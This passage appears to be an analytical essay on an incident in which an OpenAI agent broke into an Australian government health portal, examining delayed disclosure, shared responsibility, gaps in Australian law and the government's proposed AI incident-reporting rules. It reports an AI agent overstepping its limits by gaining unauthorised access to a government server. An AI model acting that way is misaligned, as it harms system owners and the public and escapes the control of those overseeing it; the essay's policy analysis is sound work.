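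Services Australia had left a dated system with a flaw that a human intruder could also have used, and it did not notice the break-in for almost three months. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). These failings don't reduce OpenAI's responsibility, just as an unlocked door doesn't excuse a burglar. The least-cost argument helps little here because the two precautions prevent different harms. Both may well be worth their cost, since monitoring by OpenAI protects every website its agents might reach and repairing the portal also keeps out other intruders.

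OpenAI discovered the break-in in August but took four weeks to report it, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. Staff at Services Australia read the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An unpredictable model may help to explain the break-in, but it doesn't explain these delays, during which people at both organisations had the information or could have looked at it.

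Some of OpenAI's later conduct suggests that faster notice was possible. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). By then OpenAI had also promised an Australian task force and issued an apology (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026), though an apology accepts moral responsibility without creating a legal duty.

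The harm looks small in a counterfactual assessment, because the files contained only aggregate statistics and technical information, but larger in a relational one. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia therefore depended on a foreign company's goodwill to learn of a break-in to its own server, and would have done so even if the agent had taken nothing.

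The legal position is less clear. Australia's main federal offence of accessing restricted data without permission applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and no OpenAI employee seems to fit that description. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but in the statement it cites, police said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

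In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, a developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A court would examine what the company did beforehand rather than what it intended, so technical evidence about testing and monitoring would be central to a trial.

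Another recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour. Albanese has promised to require such reports and create a regulator in legislation planned for 2027. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that, for now, the recommendations create no new duty. The government has published them without the review's findings, so outsiders cannot yet check who approved the test at OpenAI or who decided to keep the old portal online.
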